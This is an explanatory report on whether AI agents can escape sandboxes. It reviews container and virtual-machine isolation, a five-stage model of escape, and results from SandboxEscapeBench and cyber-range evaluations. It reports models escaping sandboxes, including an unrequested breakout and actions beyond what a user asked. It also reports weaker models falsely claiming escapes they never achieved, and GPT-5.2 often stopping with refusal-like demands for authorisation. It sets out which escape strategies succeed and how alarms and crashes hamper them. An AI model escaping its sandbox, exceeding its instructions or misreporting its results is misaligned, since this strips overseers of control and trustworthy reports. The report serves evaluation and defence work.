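# Could a moderately capable AI model plan a multi-stage escape from a sandbox?

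## What is a sandbox, and what would a multi-stage escape from one involve?

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that keeps whatever runs inside it from affecting other systems. AI developers use sandboxes for agents, which are language models that work in a loop: the model issues a command, sees the result and decides what to do next. An escape, or breakout, occurs when an agent gains access to a system or network that the sandbox's builders meant to close off. Some escapes take a single step, while a multi-stage escape requires several different steps to succeed, with later ones depending on earlier ones. How capable a model must be to manage this matters in practice to anyone who runs agents, most of all for models somewhat behind the strongest, because they are cheaper and available to more people.

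### Why developers put agents in sandboxes

Security engineers have long isolated code they do not trust, and most of what an agent runs is untrusted. Wang and Zheng's *Sandlock* (2026) mentions model-generated shell commands, scripts the agent fetches as it works, and plug-ins of unknown origin. An agent can do damage without anyone intending harm. For instance, a model may invent the name of a software package, and *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, lists malware that arrives this way among the risks. Outsiders can also hide instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection.

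Evaluators have a further reason for caution because they set out to measure dangerous abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date. When it released its sandboxing software in August 2025, it was mainly worried that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. Defences against a misaligned model that attacks its own sandbox were still being researched.

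The model usually runs outside the sandbox. In AISI's set-up, the software that queries the model runs elsewhere and sends the model's commands into the sandbox. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, stay on other servers. An agent that escapes has therefore gained access to systems outside the sandbox, but it has not moved or copied itself.

### What different sandboxes isolate

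The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to memory, files and devices. Programs in a container have their own view of files and processes, but they use the kernel of the host, the computer the container runs on. NIST (2017), the US standards agency, describes containers as a form of operating system virtualization. A program that subverts the kernel from inside a container has therefore subverted the host. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and kernel, so subverting that kernel gives a program control of only the simulated computer. To reach the host, it still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation.

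The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers ordinary containers generally too weak to be relied on alone and recommends, as a bare minimum, a virtual machine with a container inside it, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that the largest companies that serve models typically use small virtual machines or something of similar strength, while much open-source agent software relies on plain containers because they are fast and widely compatible. Wang and Zheng built an even lighter alternative, partly to avoid the overhead of starting and managing containers.

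Network restrictions control which servers an agent can contact, and they can allow none, a short list of services or the whole internet. Containers and virtual machines protect the host, but neither alone stops an agent from contacting any server its connection reaches. AISI therefore classifies isolation along three axes, for tools, host and network, and a sandbox can be strict on one and open on another. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, concerns agents that acted against real people over an internet connection the testers had opened on purpose. The agents did not break out of their virtual machine, so AISI does not count the case as an escape. By the same reasoning, an agent that reaches the internet from a sandbox meant to have no connection has escaped, even if it never touches the host.

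### From confinement to self-exfiltration

Computer scientists were working on how to confine programs half a century before there were AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, and asked how to stop the program from passing that data to the program's owner. The program could leak data in obvious ways, through files and messages. It could also leak data less visibly, by encoding it in the customer's bill or by slowing the machine down in a pattern that another program observes. Lampson called paths like the slowdown, which nobody intended for communication, covert channels.

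A program could be confined by forbidding it to call any other program, but Lampson thought this rule quite impractical, since even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead trusting the operating system and having it block each channel, though he doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Builders of agent sandboxes face the same difficulty, because an agent needs connections to do useful work and every connection is a possible way out. As AISI notes, it is also hard to predict which tools a model will need.

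Lampson's program could use only the leaks that its author had thought of. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) considered a program that searches for a way out itself. They split the problem into seven parts, including human factors, the trade-off between security and convenience, and tripwires that shut a system down when it behaves suspiciously. They also graded containment as light, medium or heavy, according to how much it would inconvenience researchers. Virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, which developers now rely on for agents, all counted as light. They doubted that light containment would hold a superintelligent system, but thought it would help against weaker ones. They saw containment as a temporary measure to make testing possible while researchers worked on the systems' values.

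The worst outcome of a sandbox escape would be for the model to copy its own weights to a server that its owner does not control. In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that whether a model can do this is the key question about misaligned models. An owner can limit the harm from a model on its own machines by stopping it, but once copies exist elsewhere, nobody is likely to find them all. Leike named three paths to self-exfiltration: persuading employees, tricking them, and exploiting security flaws in the infrastructure. Only the third overlaps with a sandbox escape. Leike noted that self-exfiltration is irrelevant for an open-weight model, since anyone can already download its parameters. An agent built on such a model can still break out of its sandbox and do harm.

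### Three ways out

The easiest way out is through a setting that someone left open by mistake. For example, a developer might grant a container more privileges than it needs or leave a management interface within its reach. The software is working as designed, so the agent only needs to find the setting, recognise what it permits and use ordinary administrative skills. Marchand and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which OpenAI's o1 model was working on a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise solved by retrieving hidden text. The model found an exposed interface on the test's host and read protected files through it. Such mistakes arise easily in developer tools and hastily built test environments, according to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, and careful configuration removes them.

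Exploiting a known but unpatched flaw requires more of the agent. In this case, researchers have published an error in the software and a fix exists, but the operator has not installed it. The agent has to work out which flaw is present, recall what specialists know about it and adapt a published method to the machine at hand. That can mean writing and compiling code, and performing a delicate series of operations in the right order. Finding the flaw and using it are separate skills. When Marchand and colleagues told two models which weakness was present, both progressed much faster early in their attempts, which suggests that finding the weakness had been slowing them down.

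An agent that needs a previously unknown flaw gets little direct help from memory. It must search a large body of software for an error, judge whether the error is useful and build a working method from scratch. Defenders have no fix to install, so only further barriers can help. Such flaws are not rare. Babcock and colleagues checked public records in 2017 and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years, at a rate that implied many more would be found. SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues' container test, leaves out unknown flaws because the set of them keeps changing, so its scores can't establish whether a model could escape this way. Models have used such flaws outside tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes part of a July 2026 breakout to flaws that were new at the time.

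The order of difficulty is approximate, because a well-known flaw with published instructions may well be easier to exploit than an obscure, undocumented setting.

### The stages of an escape

An AI agent already has access to the sandbox because its job is to run code there, whereas a human intruder usually has to break into a system first. In general terms, an escape then has five stages: noticing the limits of the environment, finding a weakness, using it, reaching something outside, and staying there.

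AISI has studied the first of these in isolation. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and told it to find out what it could. It identified AISI by name, inferred an employee's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. Each time the researchers tightened the sandbox, the agent recovered the same information another way. They had asked it to explore, and knowing its surroundings does not by itself let an agent escape, but the result suggests that sandbox builders should not rely on an agent's ignorance of them.

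The middle stages may repeat. Babcock and colleagues recommended several barriers of different kinds, arranged so that an attacker can probe an outer one only after breaking those inside it. An agent would then have to find and exploit a weakness in each barrier in turn. Staying outside is a separate problem, because an agent's run ends when its operators stop it or it uses up its computing allowance. To outlast the run, it would have to leave something running elsewhere or keep a form of access that survives. Many tests end well before this stage. In SandboxEscapeBench, reading a single file on the host counts as success, and nobody is watching for intruders.

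An agent can complete a single step by luck, and if it can retry without limit, it will eventually succeed unless the odds are hopeless. Escaping a carelessly configured container with an internet connection may take only one such step. In a multi-stage escape, a lucky step only lets the agent attempt the next one. The agent has to notice what it has gained, keep track of it through a long record of work, learn its way around an unfamiliar system, and choose a move that its new position allows. A clumsy attempt may also crash the sandbox or set off an alarm, making the earlier successes useless. Babcock and colleagues valued intrusion detection because it penalizes failed attempts and keeps an AI from accumulating partial progress over time.

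### Advance plans and adaptive search

Babcock and colleagues pictured this kind of escape as the work of a planner strong in both strategy and hacking. To make a full plan, the agent must work out all the steps, and how each makes the next possible, before it acts. But a sandbox hides most of the information such a plan would require. The agent cannot see past the first barrier, so a complete plan would have to rely on guesses or cover a great many cases.

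Adaptive search needs much less foresight. The agent tries something, reads the error message, refines the idea or drops it, and uses any opening it finds. While Marchand and colleagues were developing their test, models found four unintended escape routes. The researchers concluded that capable models look opportunistically for any path to the goal. AISI similarly said that the main agent in its own incident, faced with a hard task, "kept searching for a way through".

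Real agents mix planning and search. They plan a few moves ahead and revise as results come in. In hindsight a search can look like a plan, because the steps that worked form a chain and the failed attempts are forgotten. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what the agent had written down before it acted. The difference matters for both measurement and defence. A model that does badly when asked for a complete plan might still escape by trial and error. Withholding information about the sandbox, as Babcock and colleagues advised, mainly hampers an agent that plans, while alarms and limits on the number of attempts do more against one that searches.

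### Being able to escape and being inclined to

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is how likely it is to try unasked. Leike made this distinction for self-exfiltration, arguing that a model able to exfiltrate itself won't necessarily do so, but that once it has the ability, its owner depends on it having a low propensity to do so.

Most escape tests measure capability by asking a model to escape. AISI found that advanced models reliably get out through common configuration mistakes "when prompted to do so", which is good evidence that they can escape but almost no evidence that they are inclined to. A model that has never tried to escape may still be able to. An escape that nobody requested, like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, is evidence of both capability and inclination, at least under the conditions in which it happened.

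An escape can include both actions the model was told to take and actions it was not. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a secured sandbox and send a message to a researcher. The model succeeded, then took further actions the user had not asked for. Requests to escape can also come from people other than evaluators. Leike pointed out that someone inside or outside a company could instruct a model to exfiltrate itself. Outsiders can also use prompt injection to give an agent instructions that its operator doesn't want it to follow.

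### What "moderately capable" means

A "moderately capable" model is one that is clearly behind the frontier at a given date because it is smaller, older or cheaper. Many open-weight models belong in this group. A frontier model can become moderately capable in this sense without changing, because newer models surpass it. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was among the strongest models in the first round of tests by Marchand and colleagues. Within two months of publication, newer models were so far ahead that the researchers revised their paper. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, was well behind Opus from the outset.

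Whether a sandbox contains a model depends on the model's absolute ability and the sandbox's weaknesses, not on how the model ranks against others. The absolute ability of a mid-ranked model rises as the best models improve. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities its own models showed in July 2026.

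## How do evaluators test whether a model can break out of a container?

Evaluators usually put a model in a container with a known weakness, hide a piece of text outside the container and tell the model to retrieve the text. The most detailed published test of this kind is SandboxEscapeBench. Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute released it in March 2026 and presented it that year at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

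### A container inside a virtual machine

An escape test should let a model succeed without giving it access to anything that matters. SandboxEscapeBench runs the container inside a hardened virtual machine and puts the flag, a line of hidden text, in a file on that machine, outside the container. A model that breaks out of the container can read the flag, but it would also have to break out of the virtual machine to reach any real infrastructure. The model gets credit only if it submits the correct text, with no partial credit for getting close.

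The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a weakness the researchers planted. In eight tasks the weakness is a configuration mistake. The other ten rely on software flaws disclosed between 2016 and 2024, before any of the tested models came out. The tasks cover three layers of software. Four concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the engine and runtime, which create and run individual containers, and six concern the host and its kernel.

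A security expert sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and estimated how long a specialist would need for each:

| Level | Tasks | What a solver faces | Estimated expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | An obvious configuration mistake | Under 10 minutes |
| 2 | 3 | A well-known technique that needs little exploration | 10 to 30 minutes |
| 3 | 7 | A flaw that takes specific knowledge, or several steps | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
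| 4 | 2 | A complex flaw that takes research, compiling code or several phases | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| 5 | 3 | A flaw that takes deep understanding of the kernel or runtime | 1 to 2 hours |

The time estimates assume someone who knows container escapes, has internet access and takes a fairly direct path. Two more experts rated the tasks independently. Agreement was good overall (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but any two of the three experts chose the same level for only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks, so a one-level difference between two tasks doesn't mean much.

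### What the model gets

Evaluators tell the model that it is helping an ethical security company, that it is inside a container, and which file on the host holds the flag. They also tell it to look for weaknesses in the container's software, configuration or kernel. The model can write and run any code from a command line, and it can submit a practically unlimited number of answers. If it stops using its tools, the software prompts it to continue.

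Nobody defends the sandbox during these tests, and the model does not need to avoid detection or persuade anyone to help it. The tasks also exclude undisclosed vulnerabilities. AISI keeps a further set of tasks private for its own evaluations, partly for security and partly so that models can't learn the answers in advance.

The test is harder in some ways because the agent is simple. It reasons and runs commands in a loop, without long-term memory, a dedicated planner or a web search tool. Marchand and colleagues expect that the same model could do better with a more elaborate agent.

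In the first round, each model could read and write up to 2.5 million tokens (short words or parts of longer ones) per run. Each of the nine models was meant to attempt all 18 tasks five times, for a total of 810 runs. Seven runs were cancelled or cut short, leaving 803.

### The first results

The strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, escaped in every scored run at levels 1 and 2, which have the easier weaknesses. So did Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model. With 13 to 15 runs per level, the 95% intervals for these perfect scores extend down to about 0.8. At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both had a success rate of 0.41, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.58. No model solved a level 4 task.

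| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Overall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.52 (0.42–0.63) |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 (0.39–0.60) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 (0.30–0.50) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 (0.19–0.38) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 (0.19–0.37) |
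| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 (0.11–0.27) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 (0.10–0.25) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 (0.09–0.24) |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 (0.05–0.18) |

At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in at least four of five runs on the same three of the seven tasks, and never on the other four. Their score of 0.41 is an average across these tasks, so it doesn't mean they had a 41% chance at any given one. Each model seems to have been either able or unable to exploit a particular weakness, at least within this budget, so trying again would have helped less than the average suggests. But with only five runs per task, a model that fails all five could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

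The level 5 score for Opus 4.5 comes from two successes in five runs on a single task. The revised figures differ here from AISI's original summary, which reported that no model solved the hardest scenarios. While the researchers were building the benchmark, Opus 4.5 found an easier solution to the same task, using a different flaw from the one they intended, so the two successes may not reflect the skill level 5 is supposed to measure.

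Marchand and colleagues also give two overall success rates for Opus 4.5. They report 0.52 in their full results, but in their discussion of newer models they say it succeeded on 56% of samples. The first figure is the share of individual runs that succeeded, so it is the better measure of how often a single attempt works. The second matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, which was 10 of 18.

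### Smaller models and models that gave up

Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of its runs, and the two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, each escaped in 16%. All of these escapes were at levels 1 and 2. GPT-5-mini was the only smaller model to escape at a higher level, which it did once, at level 3. GPT-5-nano, the weakest model tested, sometimes escaped through a configuration mistake, so an operator can't count on a misconfigured container to hold even a weak model.

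Some of the weaker models also reported escapes that had not happened. Marchand and colleagues examined one transcript for each model and task, and measured how often a model that had failed claimed success. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87% of its failures and GPT-OSS-120B in 67%, compared with 7% for Haiku 4.5 and none for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. Each rate is based on at most 18 transcripts, but the differences are large. DeepSeek-R1 also submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run, and 94 in one case. This weakness would matter more in a multi-stage escape, where an agent that mistakes a failed step for a success will base its next step on that mistake.

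The scores partly measure persistence. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but escaped only about half as often. The researchers suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, though they could not check this. Another likely reason is that GPT-5.2 often stopped trying. About 46% of its runs contained language that resembled a refusal, often a demand for authorisation. It gave up before using its full token budget in 92% of its failures, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 80%. Both models could probably score higher with better elicitation, meaning methods that get a model to show its full ability in a test. Haiku 4.5 kept working until it ran out of tokens, so its score of 0.18 is a better guide to what it could do with that budget.

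Models did better when they could use more tokens. On average across the tasks, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, though individual tasks need not follow this trend. Marchand and colleagues warn that a model that hasn't solved a task within 100,000 tokens may still be able to solve it, which also complicates capability thresholds.

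The best way to use a token budget depends on the task. In some tasks, successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, as if the agent had to do a minimum amount of work to succeed. One long attempt is then better than several short ones. In other tasks, the number of tokens varied widely between successful runs, which looks more like searching until the agent gets lucky, and many short attempts may work better.

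Most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages, though more than 10% of the solutions by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 took over 100. These longer runs are more informative about multi-stage escapes because the model had to keep track of what it had already tried and learned. They still involved only one barrier, whereas cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test whether models can link dozens of steps.

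### Finding a weakness and using it

To separate finding a weakness from using it, Marchand and colleagues gave hints to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The hints sped up both models at first, but their results diverged after about 100,000 tokens. Opus 4.5 kept benefiting, and its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, while GPT-5 ended up about where it had been without hints. Finding the weakness was therefore an obstacle for Opus 4.5 on hard tasks. Given enough time, GPT-5 could apparently find as much as it was able to use, and its remaining failures had some other cause. The researchers instead hypothesize that GPT-5 learns useful things about its surroundings when it explores freely, and that a hint makes it narrow its search too soon. The results are consistent with either explanation.

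*ExploitGym*, a larger benchmark, gives an agent an input that triggers a known flaw in a program and tests whether the agent can turn it into a working attack. Its 898 cases come from real software, including the Linux kernel, and the designers vary the security protections in each case to see how much they help. Frontier models succeeded in what the designers call a "non-trivial fraction" of cases. An agent needs the same skill to get out of a container through a kernel flaw, although ExploitGym does not test escapes themselves.

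### Unintended solutions

Of the four unintended routes that models found during development, two used default access settings that the researchers had not changed on the test machine. The other two used a second published flaw in the same outdated kernel, which was easier to exploit than the flaw the task was about. In one of these cases, Opus 4.5 took the easier route even though it had a ready-made tool for the intended one. The researchers then changed the tasks to close off all four routes.

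Unintended flaws make the scores harder to interpret, since a model can pass a level 5 task with a level 3 skill if the machine also has a level 3 flaw. They are also a warning to anyone who builds sandboxes, because the security specialists who set up these containers carefully chose each one's weakness and still left other ways out.

### Newer models and saturation

Soon after the release, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models and raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 100 million. Claude Mythos Preview solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five runs. The next table shows the results for four of these models, all of which had perfect or near-perfect scores on levels 1 and 2.

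| Model | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Overall (95% interval) | Failed runs in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.84 (0.76–0.91) | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.71 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.68 (0.57–0.77) | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.66 (0.55–0.75) | 20 of 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.64 (0.54–0.74) | 15 of 32 |

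In all 14 of its failed runs, Mythos Preview broke its own sandbox while trying to exploit it and could not continue. The researchers count such a crash as a failure because, in a real deployment, it would attract attention and end the agent's run. This rule is sensible for measuring danger, but it obscures how close the model may have come to escaping. Crashes also make it hard to tell whether success on the harder tasks had levelled off at very large budgets, since the curve flattened mainly because sandboxes broke.

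Level 4 was harder for models than level 5, although human experts had expected the level 4 tasks to take them less time. Three of the four newer models never solved a level 4 task but succeeded in between a third and a half of their runs at level 5, and half of Mythos Preview's failures were at level 4. There are only two level 4 tasks, so the reason could be particular to them. Both involve orchestration software, where a crash may end a run more easily. In any case, the time a human needs only loosely predicts how hard a task is for a model.

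Some of the improvement over the first round may come from the token budget, which was forty times larger. The published results do not separate the effect of the budget from that of better models, but Opus 4.6 reached only 0.66 with the same 100 million tokens as Mythos Preview, so the model clearly matters too. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, less than five months after it released Opus 4.5. In that time the best result rose from 10 tasks solved at least once to all 18. On Cybench, an older set of capture-the-flag tasks, the best score took about 18 months to rise from around 10% to 82%.

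Marchand and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview saturates the benchmark, meaning that it scores too high for the test to measure further progress. This is true if the measure is whether a frontier model can solve each task at all, but success rates per run still have some room to improve. The benchmark is far from saturated for moderately capable models. In the first round, the smaller and open-weight models scored between 0.10 and 0.28, and a future small model that began to solve level 3 tasks reliably would stand out.

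### What a success shows about a well-configured sandbox

Every task in SandboxEscapeBench has a known weakness, so a success there is little evidence that a model could escape a container without one. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security comparison of different kinds of sandbox, distinguishes what an agent can do if a weakness exists, which SandboxEscapeBench measures, from how many weaknesses a sandbox has and how easily an agent can reach them. Estimating the chance of an escape in practice requires both. Mythos Preview's 0.84 therefore does not mean that it would escape from 84% of the containers in use, and Marchand and colleagues caution against reading their results as the likelihood of a full compromise in a defended system.

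The results show that some operators should worry about their containers. Configuration mistakes are common in practice, and a container that runs on an unpatched kernel has the same kind of weakness as a level 3 or level 5 task. The benchmark does not test containers whose operators have fixed both problems, or containers whose operators watch for intruders. The many crashes suggest that an operator who was watching would often have noticed even the best model.

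One of the eight escape challenges in Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, a separate and easier test, is a useful control because it uses a default container with no planted weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, did not escape from it. This is weak evidence because it covers only one model, which newer ones have long since surpassed.

The other seven challenges are more informative about weak models. They require the agent to write to the host, not just read a file there, but the instructions include hints about which technique to use. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, passed five of the seven and failed the same two as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one of those two, the container lacked files that the agent needed, and the other required a complex technique with several steps. A model therefore needs very little ability to exploit a simple configuration mistake when someone tells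 it how. Inspect Evals has not published results without the hints, which would show how much the small model could have worked out by itself.

### Stronger sandboxes than a container

In June 2026, *AI Code Sandboxes* found no test equivalent to SandboxEscapeBench for stronger kinds of sandbox, such as small virtual machines designed for security. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers test their isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare the designs on a shared benchmark. These gaps make it hard to say how much safer one sandbox is than another against a capable agent.

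Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes the closest thing to a test of virtual machines, a trial in which one security researcher asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in security work, to escape an ordinary virtual machine on a personal computer. The researcher counted three escapes, updating the software after each of the first two. The first is debatable, because the agent exploited a recently disclosed flaw but crashed the host before it could retrieve anything. The second used bugs that developers had already fixed, but the fixes had not reached the researcher's version of the operating system. The third took about 12 hours, during which the agent dropped several failed approaches before combining four flaws, three of them unknown at the time.

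That last escape goes beyond anything in SandboxEscapeBench, because the agent got through a stronger barrier using flaws it could not have read about. But nobody was trying to stop it, and the researcher restarted the computer by hand whenever it froze. In most real sandboxes, a crash of the whole host would have ended the attempt. The agent failed to escape from Firecracker, virtual machine software with few features for an attacker to exploit. It crashed the computer again, and the researcher thought it might have got out with more time. One trial can show that a specialised frontier model is able to make such an escape, but not how often it would succeed, and this trial did not include a moderately capable model.

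SandboxEscapeBench is safe only if the model can't escape the outer virtual machine, and by August 2026 at least one model could break out of an ordinary one. The trial means that evaluators testing the newest models now need an outer layer considerably stronger than the one they are testing. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one design, in which a second virtual machine handles all of the agent's network and storage traffic. The processor isolates the two machines from each other, and the traffic no longer passes through the host's software, where an agent might find flaws.

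Evaluators have also become more careful in running such tests. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its August incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with monitoring during tests and tighter limits on internet access.

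## How far do models get when dozens of steps must be linked?

In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had for the first time completed a simulated network attack of 32 linked steps. By November, two newer models were breaking into a better-protected network in every completed run, although its builders had not deliberately added a way in. Both results come from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. They don't contain a sandbox to escape from, but they show how long a model can keep a complicated attack going, which container tests barely measure.

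### What short exercises leave out

A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill in isolation, such as finding a flaw in a program. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, this is true even of expert-level tasks, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. The model may have to remember a password it found hours earlier, recognise the one machine where it is useful, and recover when a step fails.

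Models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or repair errors they caused themselves, according to the security company Irregular, whose *CyScenarioBench* tests models on complete attack scenarios. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar gap for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on a 32-step cyber range. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has many short tasks and only a few ranges.

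### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent must steal data from a protected internal database. The 32 steps include exploring the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing login details, moving between machines and figuring out how unfamiliar software works, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Evaluators group the steps into nine milestones to measure the progress of agents that don't finish. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the whole range, but later put the figure at about 20.

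The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of software that runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps, but models did worse on it.

Both ranges are easier than most real targets. The agent starts with access to the network, a chain of weaknesses already leads to the goal, and nobody defends the network. Actions that would normally set off an alarm carry no penalty. Each run can also be long, up to 100 million tokens in the larger tests. When the record of the agent's work grows too long for the model to read at once, the test software condenses it.

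### The first seven models

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, while Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before on the same budget.

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%. As in SandboxEscapeBench, each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount, and the gains on the ranges showed no sign of levelling off. An operator needs money to increase the budget, but no particular skill. At the prices AISI gave in July 2026, a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

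The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps, out of 14 hours for all 32. The last ten steps would therefore take an expert longer than the first 22, so counting steps makes a model look closer to finishing than it is.

On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps and never got beyond three, but they were the first to reliably complete any.

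### The first complete runs

Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of its 10 attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, so even these got just past halfway on average.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or later version, of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Ten attempts are too few to say how much better the new checkpoint was on The Last Ones, since the 95% interval is about 26% to 88% for its six successes and about 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint's three. AISI concludes from the comparison that a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new release.

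Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the ranges. GPT-5.5 scored 3 of 10 on The Last Ones, according to AISI, which published the score in the same round of results as the newer Mythos checkpoint. By July, two more models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, were getting nearly to the end of the range, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

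It is often unclear why a run stops where it does. The model may lack the skill for a particular step, or it may have lost track of what it was doing in a long task, and AISI says its progress curves cannot be used to tell which. The first Mythos checkpoint, for example, failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is almost no evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

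### Time horizons and doubling times

To track progress over several years, AISI also calculates a cyber time horizon. Its staff assign each short task the time a human expert would need, then estimate how long a task a model can complete with a given probability, usually 80%. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes when it could use 2.5 million tokens per task. The calculation excludes the cyber ranges because there were only two. A horizon of several hours therefore shows that a model can solve long self-contained exercises, but it doesn't show that the model can run a network attack for that long.

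AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon doubles every 8 months, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of nearly 6 a year.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon to eight hours requires almost five doublings, which would take about 23 months at the faster rate. Mythos Preview came out little more than six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model of its day, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated leap or the start of a faster trend.

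The estimates have several weaknesses:

- **Few long tasks.** Only six tasks take eight hours or more and the longest takes 12, so the suite can't show where the best models begin to fail.
- **Uncertain human times.** AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.
- **Few models.** The curve rests on a small number of them, although leaving out any single one changed the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0.
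- **A low token limit.** AISI keeps the limit at 2.5 million so that it can compare models over time. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated.

As with the container tasks, how long a task takes a human is only a loose guide to how hard it is for a model. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve one task that AISI thought might take an expert about 12 hours.

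Other estimates are close to AISI's. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, a LessWrong post that combined five sets of tasks ranging from under a minute to several hours, estimated about five months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software tasks, imply 4.2 months. This agreement makes it less likely that AISI's figure is a quirk of its tasks, but all of these numbers describe the best models at each date. They don't measure how quickly models of a given price or size improve.

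### Ranges with defences

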